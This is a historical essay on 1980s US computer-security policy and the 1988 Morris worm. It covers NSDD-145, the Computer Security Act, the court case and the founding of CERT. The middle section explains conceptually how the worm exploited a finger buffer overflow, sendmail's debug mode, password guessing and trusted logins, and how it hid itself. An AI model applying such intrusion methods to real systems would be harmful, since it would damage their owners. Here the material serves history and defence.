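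As written, the policy applied to executive departments, their contractors and other bodies handling sensitive information for them. The head of each department decided what was sensitive, but had to consider NSA's guidance on what information adversaries wanted. NSA would help assess threats when a department asked. Poindexter gave nobody explicit power to inspect a commercial database or turn away its customers. Later accounts make the policy sound more sweeping than it was. EPIC, for example, describes it as extending NSA's authority to computers outside the government.

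The alarm came more from what officials said and did. According to Physics Today's *Making waves*, the White House neither announced the policy nor published it for comment, and the public first heard of it on 11 November at an Information Industry Association convention. Diane Fountaine, who ran the Pentagon's information-systems directorate, told the companies there that the government would certainly protect information and that the only question was "where will the controls be applied?" Jack Simpson, president of Mead Data Central, recalled that members immediately asked how they could deny customers access or police their own systems.

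Simpson's company ran LEXIS and NEXIS, two of the largest commercial databases, which held legal documents and news. The company said that officials from the Air Force, the CIA and the FBI had already visited to ask for subscribers' names and to find out how it would react to restrictions. It then removed the unclassified technical data that the government had supplied. The account of the visit comes from the company, but the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology also wrote that some federal officials had shown interest in restricting or monitoring use of the databases.

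A Pentagon paper of September 1984 concluded that databases saved Soviet military industries years of research, and recommended screening new entries. Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) notes that the paper cited no evidence for this conclusion. Even if it was correct, restrictions would also have hurt the American researchers and companies that used the same databases.

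### The hearings of 1987

Glickman introduced a new bill, H.R. 145, on 6 January 1987, with Brooks's support. At hearings the following month, witnesses for and against NSA argued about who should set the rules for unclassified computers.

Milton Socolar, special assistant to the head of GAO, gave the agency's view on 25 February in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (Socolar, 1987). He accepted that Defense had staff and experience that NBS lacked, and that NBS would need much more capacity to do the job. But he called the military's degree of control over civilian information "worrisome". Protecting a file was not supposed to determine who could read it, yet he thought labelling files sensitive would inevitably restrict access to them in practice. Someone would have to weigh that loss against the gain in security, and he did not trust a structure dominated by Defense and NSA to do so fairly.

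Latham answered the next day that civilians were in charge because the steering group consisted of civilians of cabinet rank. That was true of the steering group, but the NTISSC wrote the policies, and 10 of its 22 members came from the Defense Department. NSA's director, William Odom, argued more convincingly that if NBS took over the civilian side, the government would build two programmes for much the same technical problem.

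Raymond Kammer, deputy director of NBS, did not accept that the bill would cause duplication, though he agreed that NSA had technical skills his agency was unlikely to acquire. He said the two agencies had worked well together so far and that the bill would remove a possible source of conflict. He was much more critical of Poindexter's definition of sensitive information, which he thought covered any data that anyone would spend money on.

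Banks also objected to NSA's announcement that it would not recertify the Data Encryption Standard after 1988. They used this cipher, which NBS had issued for civilian use, to protect electronic transfers. A security manager at BankAmerica said the announcement had already slowed the use and development of encryption in finance. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that citizens would have no legal way to overturn NSA's decisions about what was sensitive, because the agency had no public charter. The IEEE, an engineers' association, warned that restrictions on unclassified research would hurt American industry.

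Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, withdrew NTISSP No. 2 on 16 March 1987, after negotiations with the House committees and before the bill reached a vote. The committee's report attributes the withdrawal partly to the witnesses' opposition. The critics had a good case, but the timing also helped them. Poindexter had already lost his job over the Iran-contra affair, in which officials had secretly sold arms to Iran, and the scandal had given the White House a reputation for secrecy. On 17 March, Poindexter appeared before Brooks's committee and invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Physics Today concluded that Reagan's new advisers no longer wanted to risk a fight over unclassified information.

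### The Computer Security Act

On 12 May the budget director, James Miller, told the House that the administration would support a suitable bill. NSA's technical guidelines would be only advisory for civilian systems. Reagan signed the Computer Security Act of 1987 the following January.

Under the act, NBS wrote the standards for protecting sensitive information in federal computer systems, and the Secretary of Commerce could make them compulsory. NBS had to draw on NSA's guidelines, but only where it judged that they suited civilian needs. NSA kept responsibility for classified systems. The act also exempted computers used for intelligence, cryptologic work, military command and weapons, even when the information in them was unclassified. The president could overrule a standard, but he had to do so himself and notify Congress. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology explained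 that the act in effect canceled NSDD-145's authority over systems holding unclassified information.

Congress kept the definition of sensitive information almost as broad as Poindexter's. The act covered any information whose loss or misuse could harm the national interest, the running of federal programmes or people's privacy, which the IEEE's witness also thought too vague. The important changes were that a civilian agency now wrote the rules and that calling information sensitive gave nobody a new right to withhold it. Socolar had asked for a clause protecting the Freedom of Information Act, and the bill that went to the House in June included one. It did not include his other suggestion, that agencies announce in advance which systems they meant to label sensitive.

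Federal agencies had six months to identify their sensitive systems and a year to write a security plan for each. They also had to train the systems' users. The Congressional Budget Office expected about 10,000 plans. It estimated that the act would cost NBS $4–5 million a year, and all agencies $20–25 million in 1988 and $15–20 million a year after that. The government was spending more than $15 billion a year on computing, so the act would add about 0.2 per cent at most.

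The act had modest results. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a 1994 study for Congress, found that agencies followed the act's rules but not necessarily its full intent. For example, they wrote the required plans but could still neglect security when designing new systems. Agencies had too little incentive to improve security and faced too few penalties for neglecting it.

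The act did not provide for incident response either. Glickman's subcommittee had called for computer-abuse reporting in 1984, but the act's new duties covered standards, plans and training. The act also created an advisory board on computer security and privacy, which Willis Ware chaired from July 1989. In 1991, more than two years after the Morris worm, the board was still warning officials that federal agencies lacked formal arrangements for responding to computer emergencies.

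### The computer-crime laws and the film

Congress also made breaking into certain computers a federal crime. It passed the first such law, the Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in October 1984, a month after Reagan signed NSDD-145, and amended it in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Together the two acts prohibited unauthorised access to "Federal interest computers", which included machines holding national-security or financial data. They also set penalties for pirate bulletin boards, early online message systems on which people shared information useful for fraud. In 1990 a jury convicted Robert Morris, who wrote the worm, under the 1986 act.

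The *WarGames* clip that lawmakers had watched in 1983 was one of several arguments for a criminal law. John Tompkins, who ran a Bar Association survey of computer crime in business and government, testified in September 1984 that respondents saw a need for federal legislation. Most of the problems they described came from insiders, who would not have needed a dialling program like the one Lightman uses in the film.

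*WarGames* may have helped to produce NSDD-145, and it also has a documented but distant connection with the Computer Security Act, which undid half of the directive. Glickman based H.R. 2889 partly on the 1983 hearings, and H.R. 145 partly on H.R. 2889. The committee's 1987 account mentions the hearings but not the film.

### The 1989 memorandum and NSD-42

The act required NBS, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, to work closely with NSA, and the two agencies had to agree on how to do so. NSA director William Studeman and Kammer, by then acting director of NIST, signed a memorandum of understanding in late March 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989).

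Six weeks later GAO told Congress that NIST had conceded too much to NSA. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, was most concerned about a new technical working group with three members from each agency. The group had to check that anything NIST planned to make public about a planned security technique for sensitive information was consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of commerce and defense, who could send it through the National Security Council to the president, and nothing could go ahead until the matter was resolved.

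NSA could therefore hold up a civilian standard before it was developed. Under the act, the president could reject a standard only openly and with notice to Congress, but a dispute under the memorandum could be settled in private. NIST replied that the review applied only to proposals for new research and gave the group no power to approve standards. Socolar thought that even a review of research proposals would let NSA delay projects that NIST considered worthwhile. He also objected that NIST had to accept NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without further evaluation, and that the memorandum listed research duties for NSA but none for NIST.

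He conceded that NIST might still exercise strong control in practice, since the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce. EPIC is more critical and attributes two disputed projects of the 1990s to the working group: the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government obtain the keys, and a federal standard for digital signatures. EPIC is not neutral, since its director had testified against the memorandum. But NIST was in fact weak, because it still depended on NSA for expertise in codes, as NBS had before the act, even though Congress had given it the final say.

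President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 with NSD-42 on 5 July 1990. The National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990), the text of the new directive, gives authority only over national security systems, meaning those that hold classified information or serve intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. It drops the 1984 offer of help to private companies with sensitive information. Officials kept the text classified until 1992, when they released most of it to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

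Within those limits, the 1984 structure survived almost intact. A committee of the National Security Council, chaired by the Defense Department, replaced the cabinet-level steering group. The NTISSC got a new name but kept the same 22 seats. The same assistant secretary of defense chaired it, and NSA staffed its permanent office. The Secretary of Defense remained executive agent, and NSA's director remained national manager, with a centre for evaluating secure systems. Civilian agencies with unclassified computers now had to go to NIST. In 1991 NIST was offering them help with subjects ranging from security planning to viruses, but it charged for detailed work.

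## How the Morris worm spread and was stopped, November 1988

When the Morris worm appeared, the Computer Security Act was ten months old and federal agencies were still writing the security plans it required. The act covered only federal systems, while much of the internet belonged to universities and companies. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) describes an internet of more than 500 networks linking over 60,000 computers, up from about 50 networks five years earlier. Owners were responsible for the security of their own computers, each network had its own managers, and nobody managed the internet as a whole.

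Robert Tappan Morris, the worm's author, was 23 and in his first term as a graduate student at Cornell. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was by writing a program that would spread widely without drawing attention. His father, also called Robert Morris, was chief scientist of the NSA's National Computer Security Center.

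Infected computers held only the worm's machine code, so programmers at several universities translated it back into readable code. Spafford compared three of these reconstructions in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) and found that they differed only in minor details. The program's behavior is therefore much better established than most of the story around it.

### Four ways into a computer

The worm ran on VAX and Sun-3 computers that used a version of the Unix operating system developed at the University of California, Berkeley. To get into another machine, it needed to reach a shell there, a program that carries out typed commands. It had four ways to do this.

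One way the worm broke in was through the finger service, which gave people on other machines a user's full name or telephone extension. The service put each request into a buffer, an area of memory with room for 512 bytes, without checking whether it would fit. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra 24 overwrote neighbouring memory, including the address of the instruction the computer would run when the finger program finished. The new address pointed to a few instructions inside the worm's own request, which the computer then ran, starting a shell. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Morris had written these instructions only for the VAX, and on a Sun the finger program crashed.

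The worm also got in through sendmail, the program that passed mail between Unix machines. Sendmail had a debug mode for testing, in which a sender could address a message to a program instead of a person. The worm switched this mode on and mailed its commands to a shell. Machines in normal use did not need to let outsiders use debug mode, but Sun shipped its software with the mode available, and many administrators left it that way because sendmail was hard to set up and they used the mode themselves.

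The worm also guessed passwords. Unix stored them in scrambled form in a file that every user could read. The worm scrambled its guesses the same way and compared them with the file, which avoided failed login attempts that a security log would record. It tried a blank password, the account name, the account name doubled or reversed, and the user's own names. Then it tried a built-in list of 432 words, followed by the computer's own dictionary. According to Spafford, earlier experience suggested that the simplest guesses could find up to 30 per cent of passwords where users were careless. When a guess worked, the worm tried the same password on the user's accounts elsewhere.

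Finally, Unix let administrators and users list other machines whose users could log in without a password. These trusted logins saved typing on a local network, but they also often let a worm on one machine spread to the others.

Only the finger and sendmail holes came from faulty programs. In *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley (1989) thought the other two would be much harder to close, because people disliked typing passwords on machines they used every day and would write them down if they had too many. Morris's father had co-written a published paper about Unix security, and Seeley noted that the worm's author had drawn on it for his attacks.

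Some people already knew about each of the two programming faults. According to Eichin and Rochlis's *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), several people had told Berkeley that sendmail came with debug mode enabled, but Berkeley's next release still had it enabled. In May 1988, students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, apparently broke into a system through a similar overflow in the finger program that users ran themselves. The administrator there noticed that the network service had the same flaw, but Seeley found no sign that Berkeley had logged a report of it. An office that collected such reports might have got the finger service repaired before November, but to get sendmail fixed it would also have needed some influence over software suppliers.

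After reaching a shell, the worm sent the target a 99-line program as source code, the text a programmer writes, and used the target's own compiler to make it runnable. This small program connected back to the first computer, authenticated itself with an agreed number and fetched the rest of the worm in two versions, one for VAX computers and one for Suns. The shell tried to build and start each version until one worked. The worm therefore needed a working compiler on the target, and defenders soon exploited that requirement.

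### Targets and camouflage

The worm first attacked gateways, the computers that joined one network to another. It then tried machines named in lists of trusted computers and in files that told a computer where to forward a user's mail. These were good targets because they were likely to be running and to accept a login from the infected computer. When it ran out of names, the worm tried random addresses on nearby networks.

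Morris tried hard to hide the worm. It renamed itself "sh", the name of an ordinary shell, so that an administrator listing the running programs would see nothing unusual. About every three minutes it started a new copy of itself and ended the old one, so that no copy built up a suspicious amount of computing time. It read its files into memory, deleted them from the disk and kept the text inside the program in a simple code. One routine was apparently meant to send a byte to a computer at Berkeley about once in 15 infections, perhaps to throw suspicion on people there, but Morris made a mistake in it and it never sent anything.

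The analyses agree that the worm did not delete or change anyone's files, send home the passwords it had guessed, or try to gain an administrator's powers. Spafford judged the program benign in intent, provided that there was only one version.

### Why the computers slowed down

A single copy of the worm would hardly have affected a computer, but Morris knew that several copies would. He therefore programmed each new copy to check for another on the same machine. If it found one, the two used random numbers to determine which would stop.

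He worried, though, that administrators could exploit this check by running a decoy that answered like a worm and made every real one quit, so he made about one copy in seven skip the check. These copies never took part in a later draw, so they kept running until somebody killed them or shut the computer down. If 70 copies reached a machine, about 10 would skip the check. Even if the check left only one of the other 60, the machine would be running about 11 worms.

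Seventy was a plausible number. Seeley reports that one site at Utah received nearly 150 attacks through sendmail alone on 3 November. If all of them had succeeded, they would have left about 21 permanent copies.

The Second Circuit describes a slightly different rule, in which the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and copied itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes. Spafford and Seeley are more reliable on this point because they worked from the code, but both versions leave about 10 extra copies out of 70. The judges add that Morris underestimated how often copies would return to the same machine. He also counted on computers being shut down every week or two, which would have cleared out the worms if they had built up slowly.

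The one-in-seven rule was one of several mistakes. A copy chosen to quit kept working until it had tried the easy passwords and ten words from its list on every account. New copies did not inherit their parent's record of infected machines, so they promptly attacked the parent's machine. Copies arriving within 5 to 20 seconds of each other could also fail to detect one another. On a slow machine, the exchange of numbers often timed out, and the new copy then ran with no further checks, slowing the machine even more. A much smaller fraction than one in seven, say one in 1,000, would have reduced the build-up of copies but might not have prevented it.

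Seeley's log of the main computer science machine at Utah shows how fast this happened. (He gives Pacific times; all times here are Eastern.) The worm got in at 11:49 p.m. on 2 November. The load average, the number of jobs running or waiting for the processor, was normally between 0.5 and 2 in the evening. It reached 5 at 12:21 a.m. and 16 at 1:01. By 1:06, 77 minutes after the first infection, the machine had hit its limit of 100 active programs and nobody could use it. Jeff Forys, who worked there, killed the worms at 1:20, but by 1:41 new ones had pushed the load to 27. He shut the computer down at 1:49. At 2:21 the load was 37, although he was still killing worms as they appeared.

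This overload caused nearly all the harm, and it also exposed the worm. Eichin and Rochlis call the flaws in the check critical to the worm's "failure", since administrators noticed the worm only because their machines became so slow. If Morris had got the arithmetic right, the worm might have kept spreading for days before anyone looked for it.

### The night of 2 November

Logs at Cornell show someone testing the sendmail attack from 19 October. They also show the worm running there at 5:02 p.m. on Wednesday 2 November and reaching a second Cornell machine two minutes later, in what may have been a last test. The court found that Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide his connection with it. *The Morris Worm*, an FBI history page, puts the release at around 8:30 p.m., which fits the first reports from elsewhere, as Stanford and the RAND Corporation both had the worm at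 about 9 o'clock.

The worm reached Berkeley between 10 and 11 p.m. By 11:40 staff there had worked out how it used sendmail and trusted logins, and had begun switching off the services involved. People elsewhere took longer to understand it. Pascal Chesnais of the MIT Media Lab noticed strange programs after 10 p.m. and took them for "a local runaway program". He and his colleagues killed them and went out for dinner and ice cream. When they realised that the programs were coming in by mail, they cut the lab off from the campus network.

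Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center, who was working with the Berkeley group that night, sent the first public warning at 2:28 a.m. to a mailing list for people who ran internet computers. He named five sites under attack and suggested turning off several services, including mail. At 3:10 Chesnais posted a notice at the Media Lab that the lab would accept no outside mail until someone had worked out how to stop the virus and how to spread the cure without email.

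At 6:46 a.m. Clifford Stoll, then at Harvard, sent out his own account after phoning system managers on both coasts. In *Virus on the Arpanet*, Stoll (1988) described hundreds or thousands of jobs bringing Unix machines to a standstill and warned that the program was spreading fast over Milnet, the military's unclassified network. He added, "I'm tired, so don't believe everything that follows".

### The warning that came on Saturday

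Morris had seen that the worm was out of control and contacted Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to the mailing list Yee had used. It was the most useful message of the night, but it was stuck in a queue. Sudduth advised administrators to repair or switch off the finger service, rebuild sendmail without debug mode, and turn off the service that let the worm use guessed passwords on other machines. Eichin and Rochlis believed that only the worm's author could have known so much about the finger attack by then.

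The message stalled at a mail relay that was out of action for most of the crisis because its operators were fighting the worm, and it reached the mailing list's computer only after the emergency was over. Eichin and Rochlis say it waited at the relay for 20 hours, but the header they print shows it entering the relay at 3:47 a.m. on Thursday and reaching the mailing list's computer at 2:23 a.m. on Saturday, nearly 47 hours later. Seeley also says the delay was almost two days.

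If the warning had arrived promptly, people would have known about the security hole in finger almost 19 hours before Berkeley published a repair for it. They might not have listened, though, because the warning came from an obviously false address and they had no way of checking it.

Even where mail still worked, important messages could go unread. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the finger attack at about 8 a.m. on Thursday and mailed a colleague, Mike Karels. Karels was busy dealing with the crisis and did not see the message for 12 hours, according to Seeley. People at MIT and elsewhere spent that day working out the same attack.

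### Fixes by phone and mailing list

Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out the first set of fixes at 5:58 a.m. on Thursday, about 13 hours after the worm's first run at Cornell. He explained how to remove debug mode from sendmail. He also advised administrators to rename the compiler and the linker, which the worm needed to build itself on a new machine. Renaming them worked even against break-in methods that nobody had discovered yet.

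Administrators tried many other defences over the next two days. Eichin and Rochlis later judged how well they had worked:

| Defence | Effect on the worm | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting from the network | Stopped it | Often inconvenient |
| Turning off mail | Did not stop it | Inconvenient, also for sites that got their mail through the machine |
| Removing debug mode from sendmail | Worked only with other fixes | None |
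| Switching off the finger service | Worked only with other fixes | Annoying |
| Renaming the compiler and linker | Stopped it | Some inconvenience |
| Creating a directory called "sh" where the worm built itself | Stopped it from spreading | None |
| Making users replace weak passwords | Worked only with other fixes | Fell on those with weak passwords |

The directory trick worked because the worm tried to give its program that name and could not overwrite a directory. An administrator who had heard of the trick could apply it with a single command.

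Many sites had trouble learning of Bostic's fix. Because the worm could arrive by mail, they had shut down their mail, which Eichin and Rochlis call a serious mistake. This blocked Bostic's instructions but still let the worm in through finger or a guessed password. Sites that relayed mail for others cut them off as well. Disconnecting from the network completely did keep the worm out, but sites that did so had to get the repairs by telephone. Some sites also turned off Usenet, a system of public discussion groups that would otherwise have carried the fixes. At 11:30 a.m. on Thursday, the Defense Communications Agency closed the gateways between Milnet and the ARPANET and kept them closed until 11 a.m. on Friday.

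It is hard to blame the administrators who cut their outside connections. They did not know whether the program was destroying data, and a manager with no Unix expert could not tell which repair to trust. GAO reports that staff at the Los Alamos National Laboratory had this problem when they received conflicting advice. But MIT and Berkeley stayed connected throughout, and they did most of the work that ended the outbreak.

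The people fighting the worm had no plan for working together. Bostic spent much of Thursday answering calls from panicked administrators. By chance, about 40 experienced Unix managers and programmers were in Berkeley for an annual workshop that began that morning, which gave the university plenty of expert help but left several of their home institutions without it. At Purdue, Spafford forwarded messages to everyone he thought should see them. At 9:20 p.m. he turned his list of addresses into a mailing list, which Eichin and Rochlis found invaluable because it reached the right people almost immediately, even with parts of the network down.

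Around 6 p.m. on Thursday, Ron Hoffmann at MIT saw an attack coming from a machine that he and his colleagues had believed immune because its sendmail had no debug mode. The worm was running there under a user name that only the finger service used. Bill Sommerfeld, a programmer who worked with the MIT group, guessed that the worm had got in through an overflow. He tested the idea with a harmless program that got in the same way and sent back the word "Bozo!" Bostic posted a repaired finger service at 10:18 that evening.

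This closed the programming holes, but nobody could yet rule out hidden damage or a delayed attack. Teams at MIT and Berkeley worked through the night to reconstruct the code. By 3:40 a.m. on Friday, the MIT group had the worm running on a small network isolated from the rest of the campus, where they could watch it. When they called Berkeley two hours later to exchange results, they had some trouble persuading the person who answered Bostic's phone that they weren't the attackers, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers*. On Friday afternoon they announced that the two groups had taken the whole program apart. Bostic then jokingly posted a list of fixes for the worm's own bugs.

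GAO says that most sites were free of the worm by Friday evening. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), a history circulated among the internet's engineers, puts the cleanup at 48 to 72 hours and credits university computer science staff. Government agencies and companies were slower to recognise the problem. Participants at a post-mortem that the National Computer Security Center hosted on 8 November agreed that federal staff had played only a small part.

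Permanent repairs took longer. More than a month after the outbreak, several manufacturers had reportedly not supplied customers with fixes for sendmail and finger. One large manufacturer told GAO that a single flaw could require about 12 patches, because it sold several kinds of computer with several versions of Unix on each, and that a hasty patch could open a new security hole.

### The argument over publishing the code

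The researchers who had reconstructed the worm then disagreed about who should see its source code. The MIT and Berkeley teams decided to describe how the worm worked but keep their code private. They reasoned that writing a worm from a description took skill, but anyone with the source could add a line that erased files and release it again before most sites had made repairs.

Spafford thought withholding the worm's source code could only buy time. By 8 December he knew of at least eleven reconstructions, and he assumed there were many more. Administrators and software makers also had good reason to want the code, since they needed to be sure they had closed every hole. He still left it out of his own report.

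The government intervened forcefully only once, over a less useful version of the code. On 9 November Rich Kulawiec of Purdue offered other researchers a listing of the worm's machine instructions. The National Computer Security Center telephoned several people at the university to have it removed, the matter reached Purdue's president, and the university deleted the file. *With Microscope and Tweezers* argues that the center had worried about the wrong thing, because any infected site could easily produce the same listing. The calls also offended the people at Purdue, who were among the few experts on the worm. Meanwhile, reporters heard rumours about the code and mistook them for reports of a second outbreak.

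### Six thousand computers?

Nobody counted the computers that the worm infected. Most accounts put the number at 6,000, or a tenth of the internet, an estimate that goes back to a Boston television crew's interview on Thursday evening with Jeff Schiller, who managed MIT's network, and James Bruce, the university's vice-president for information systems. They said that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, a paper by their colleagues, calls the infection rate "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that applying this rate nationwide would give 6,000 machines, while others announced that the worm had hit "at least 6,000". The FBI's page still repeats the estimate.

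Applying MIT's rate to other sites makes little sense, even if the guess was right for MIT. The worm could run only on VAXes and Sun-3s with Berkeley-style Unix, and sites differed in how many of those machines they had and how carefully they managed them.

GAO quotes a lower estimate of 1,000 to 3,000, roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the internet, from a Harvard researcher, almost certainly Stoll, who had questioned users over the network. Questioning users was a better method than multiplying a guess, though the result depended on who replied. In an early report, Paul Flaherty of Stanford wrote that the worm had got to "most of the campus UNIX machines", of which there were around 2,500. If he meant that it had infected them, Stanford alone had more than 1,000 cases, which is hard to reconcile with the bottom of the researcher's range. He may have meant only that the worm had tried to infect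 them. A total in the low thousands seems most likely, but the evidence does not exclude 6,000.

The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure must be too low, because two laboratories, NASA Ames and Lawrence Livermore, estimated their losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time. The Second Circuit gives a range of $200 to more than $53,000 for each site. Livermore's estimate is nearly twice that upper figure, so the sites were probably not all counting the same things. Some may have counted every hour their staff spent on the worm, including hours they would have paid for anyway.

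At the other extreme, *Viruses Epidemic Here* repeats an estimate of $96 million for 6,200 computers, or about $15,500 each. That is a lot for stopping some programs, installing a few fixes and losing two days' use of a computer whose files were intact. The estimate came from an association of computer-security companies, which stood to gain from alarm about viruses. A commission at Cornell dismissed it as "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving".

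The worm destroyed no data, and it did not reach classified or operational military systems, which were on separate networks. Experts cited by GAO thought small changes would have let it erase files, or alter them unnoticed for weeks. They were right that this would have been easy, since the worm could already run commands on thousands of machines. Officials therefore had good reason to worry about the next worm, even though this one had cost relatively little.

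The publicity was also out of proportion to the damage. About ten television crews and 25 reporters came to MIT's press conference on Friday. The MIT team recalled that several of them seemed disappointed that the world was not moments from war. CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre, recalled in *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023) that the worm was the top story in international news for days.

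### The Cornell commission

Another friend of Morris's called the *New York Times* anonymously to say that the worm was a harmless experiment gone wrong. In a later call, the friend accidentally revealed the author's initials, RTM, and the newspaper soon learned his full name.

Cornell appointed a commission under M. Stuart Lynn, its vice-president for information technologies, with members from computer science, physics, engineering and law. The commission examined Morris's computer files, telephone records and technical reports from other universities. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* reported in April 1989 that the commission had found he acted alone. Morris declined to be interviewed, so the commission could only speculate about his motives. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* quotes the commission's suggestion that the worm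 may have been just the "unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker". The commission did not consider him a genius or a criminal, and thought that many students could have written the program if they had known of the flaws it exploited.

The commission particularly rejected the idea that releasing the worm was "an heroic event" that had exposed weak security. People who knew Morris had defended him in similar terms. The commission answered that specialists already knew Unix had many security flaws. They did, and they knew about sendmail's debug mode, but Seeley knew of nobody who had used the hole in the finger service before, and Berkeley repaired it only after the attack. Morris therefore did draw attention to something new, though he could have done so by sending Berkeley a message.

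### United States v. Morris

Prosecutors indicted Morris in 1989 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. A conviction was uncertain. In June 1989, GAO noted that nobody had used the act to prosecute a case involving a virus, that it left important terms undefined and that juries might struggle with the technical evidence. A jury convicted Morris in 1990, the first conviction under the act. Judge Howard Munson sentenced him to three years' probation with no prison time, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

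Morris appealed on two points of law. The act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby causes losses of at least $1,000. One of his points was that "intentionally" applied to the losses too, so the government had to prove that he meant to stop people using their computers. The records of Congress gave him some support, since a House committee had called the offence "malicious damage".

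The Second Circuit disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 law had required the offender to act "knowingly" both in getting access and in doing harm. When Congress rewrote the provision in 1986, it put "intentionally" before the words about access but no similar term before the words about harm. The Senate's report showed that senators wanted to protect people who stumbled into someone else's files by accident. Morris had meant to get into other people's computers, so it made no difference that he had not meant to bring them down.

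He also argued that he had at most exceeded the access he was allowed, which this part of the act did not punish. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone on the network was free to send mail to other machines or make finger requests. The judges replied that he had used holes in sendmail and finger to get into computers by a route that nobody had authorised, instead of using the programs to send mail or look people up. The worm had also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. They upheld the conviction on 7 March 1991.

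## The founding of the CERT Coordination Center, 1988–1989

In response to the Morris worm, DARPA announced a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December 1988, 34 days after the outbreak. The team was already taking calls when prosecutors indicted Morris in 1989. Many of the papers behind the decision to create it were released under the Freedom of Information Act and are online at the National Security Archive (2019). They show that the Pentagon wanted a larger national centre designed by NSA and NIST, and regarded DARPA's team in Pittsburgh as a prototype for it.

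### The post-mortem and the DARPA memo

On the afternoon of Friday 4 November, DARPA's director, Raymond Colladay, told reporters that he had started a study that day of the worm's lessons. In the Department of Defense's transcript, *News Briefing by Dr Raymond S Colladay* (1988), a reporter asks why the research network lacked safeguards that DARPA knew about, and Colladay replies that "it's a cost trade". The network existed so that universities could exchange information freely, and stricter checks on users would have cost money and made the network less convenient.

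The following Tuesday, 8 November, the National Computer Security Center brought together more than 75 people who had dealt with the worm, from universities, government laboratories, the armed services, the FBI, the CIA and NIST. The *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) record each site's experience. Harvard's researchers complained that they could not coordinate with other infected sites. The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the military's Milnet, admitted that its monitoring centre had noticed nothing, because the worm's traffic looked like routine activity. Nobody rang the centre until early Thursday morning. The people whose machines were slowing down therefore had to raise the alarm, and they did not know whom to tell.

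The meeting agreed unanimously on 11 recommendations. The first was a coordination centre, supported jointly by NIST and NSA, where site managers could report problems and get solutions at any hour. Participants also wanted:

- a bank of telephone lines with recorded messages, in case the network itself went down
- a team of specialists chosen in advance, since taking a hostile program apart required detailed knowledge of the system it attacked
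- a way to check that a repair was genuine, and legal protection for people who distributed repairs in good faith
- training for system operators, some of whom had refused to believe it in 1986 when they heard that a German hacker had got into their system.

Two passages in the recommendations made NSA's position awkward. The first was a concession that any government plan would need the trust of the "old boy network" of computer scientists who had stopped the worm. The second, a caveat at the end, was that the recommendations covered both classified and unclassified systems, so under the Computer Security Act neither NSA nor NIST could carry them out alone.

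Two DARPA programme managers at the meeting, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, had spent about 72 hours passing information between the groups fighting the worm. They dated their own proposal the same day. Scherlis (1988), in *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus*, recommended a "National Computer Infection Action Team" to coordinate the response to emergencies, check rumours and promote prevention. The team was to check rumours because a hoax about a coming virus in May 1988 had caused a lot of needless defensive work. DARPA reused many of its procedures from the hoax when the worm arrived.

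The team would have had three levels. Senior officers at the top would give it enough authority to act quickly, and officials below them would provide support within the government. The memo called the third level, the "Associates", the heart of the team. They would be leading systems programmers from industry, government and research, serving fixed terms, and appointment would be a mark of professional distinction. A small permanent staff would run a freephone number and two computers, one on the internet and one that members could dial into if the internet failed.

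Scherlis and Squires also explained why such a team would still be needed even if systems were better designed. The faulty mail and finger programs ran outside the kernel, the trusted core that Anderson's panel had wanted. In their memo, they therefore conjectured that a similar worm could still spread between machines with the most secure kernels, although it could not damage protected data. They asked for more research on secure systems, but were just as concerned with preserving what had worked that week, and wrote that "any formalized response mechanism must be at least as efficient as the current process".

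### The agreement of 14 November

According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*, Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, met Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, by chance on 14 November, and they agreed to set up the team in Pittsburgh. The article draws on interviews with Scherlis and CERT's first director, Richard Pethia. Druffel (2017), in *A Technical History of the SEI*, describes a more deliberate process, in which DARPA asked the SEI, in the week after the worm, to propose a way for experts to work together on future attacks. Both accounts may be true if DARPA had already made its request and the chance meeting led to the agreement. Druffel says in a footnote that the account of the agreement rests on his own and Scherlis's private recollections.

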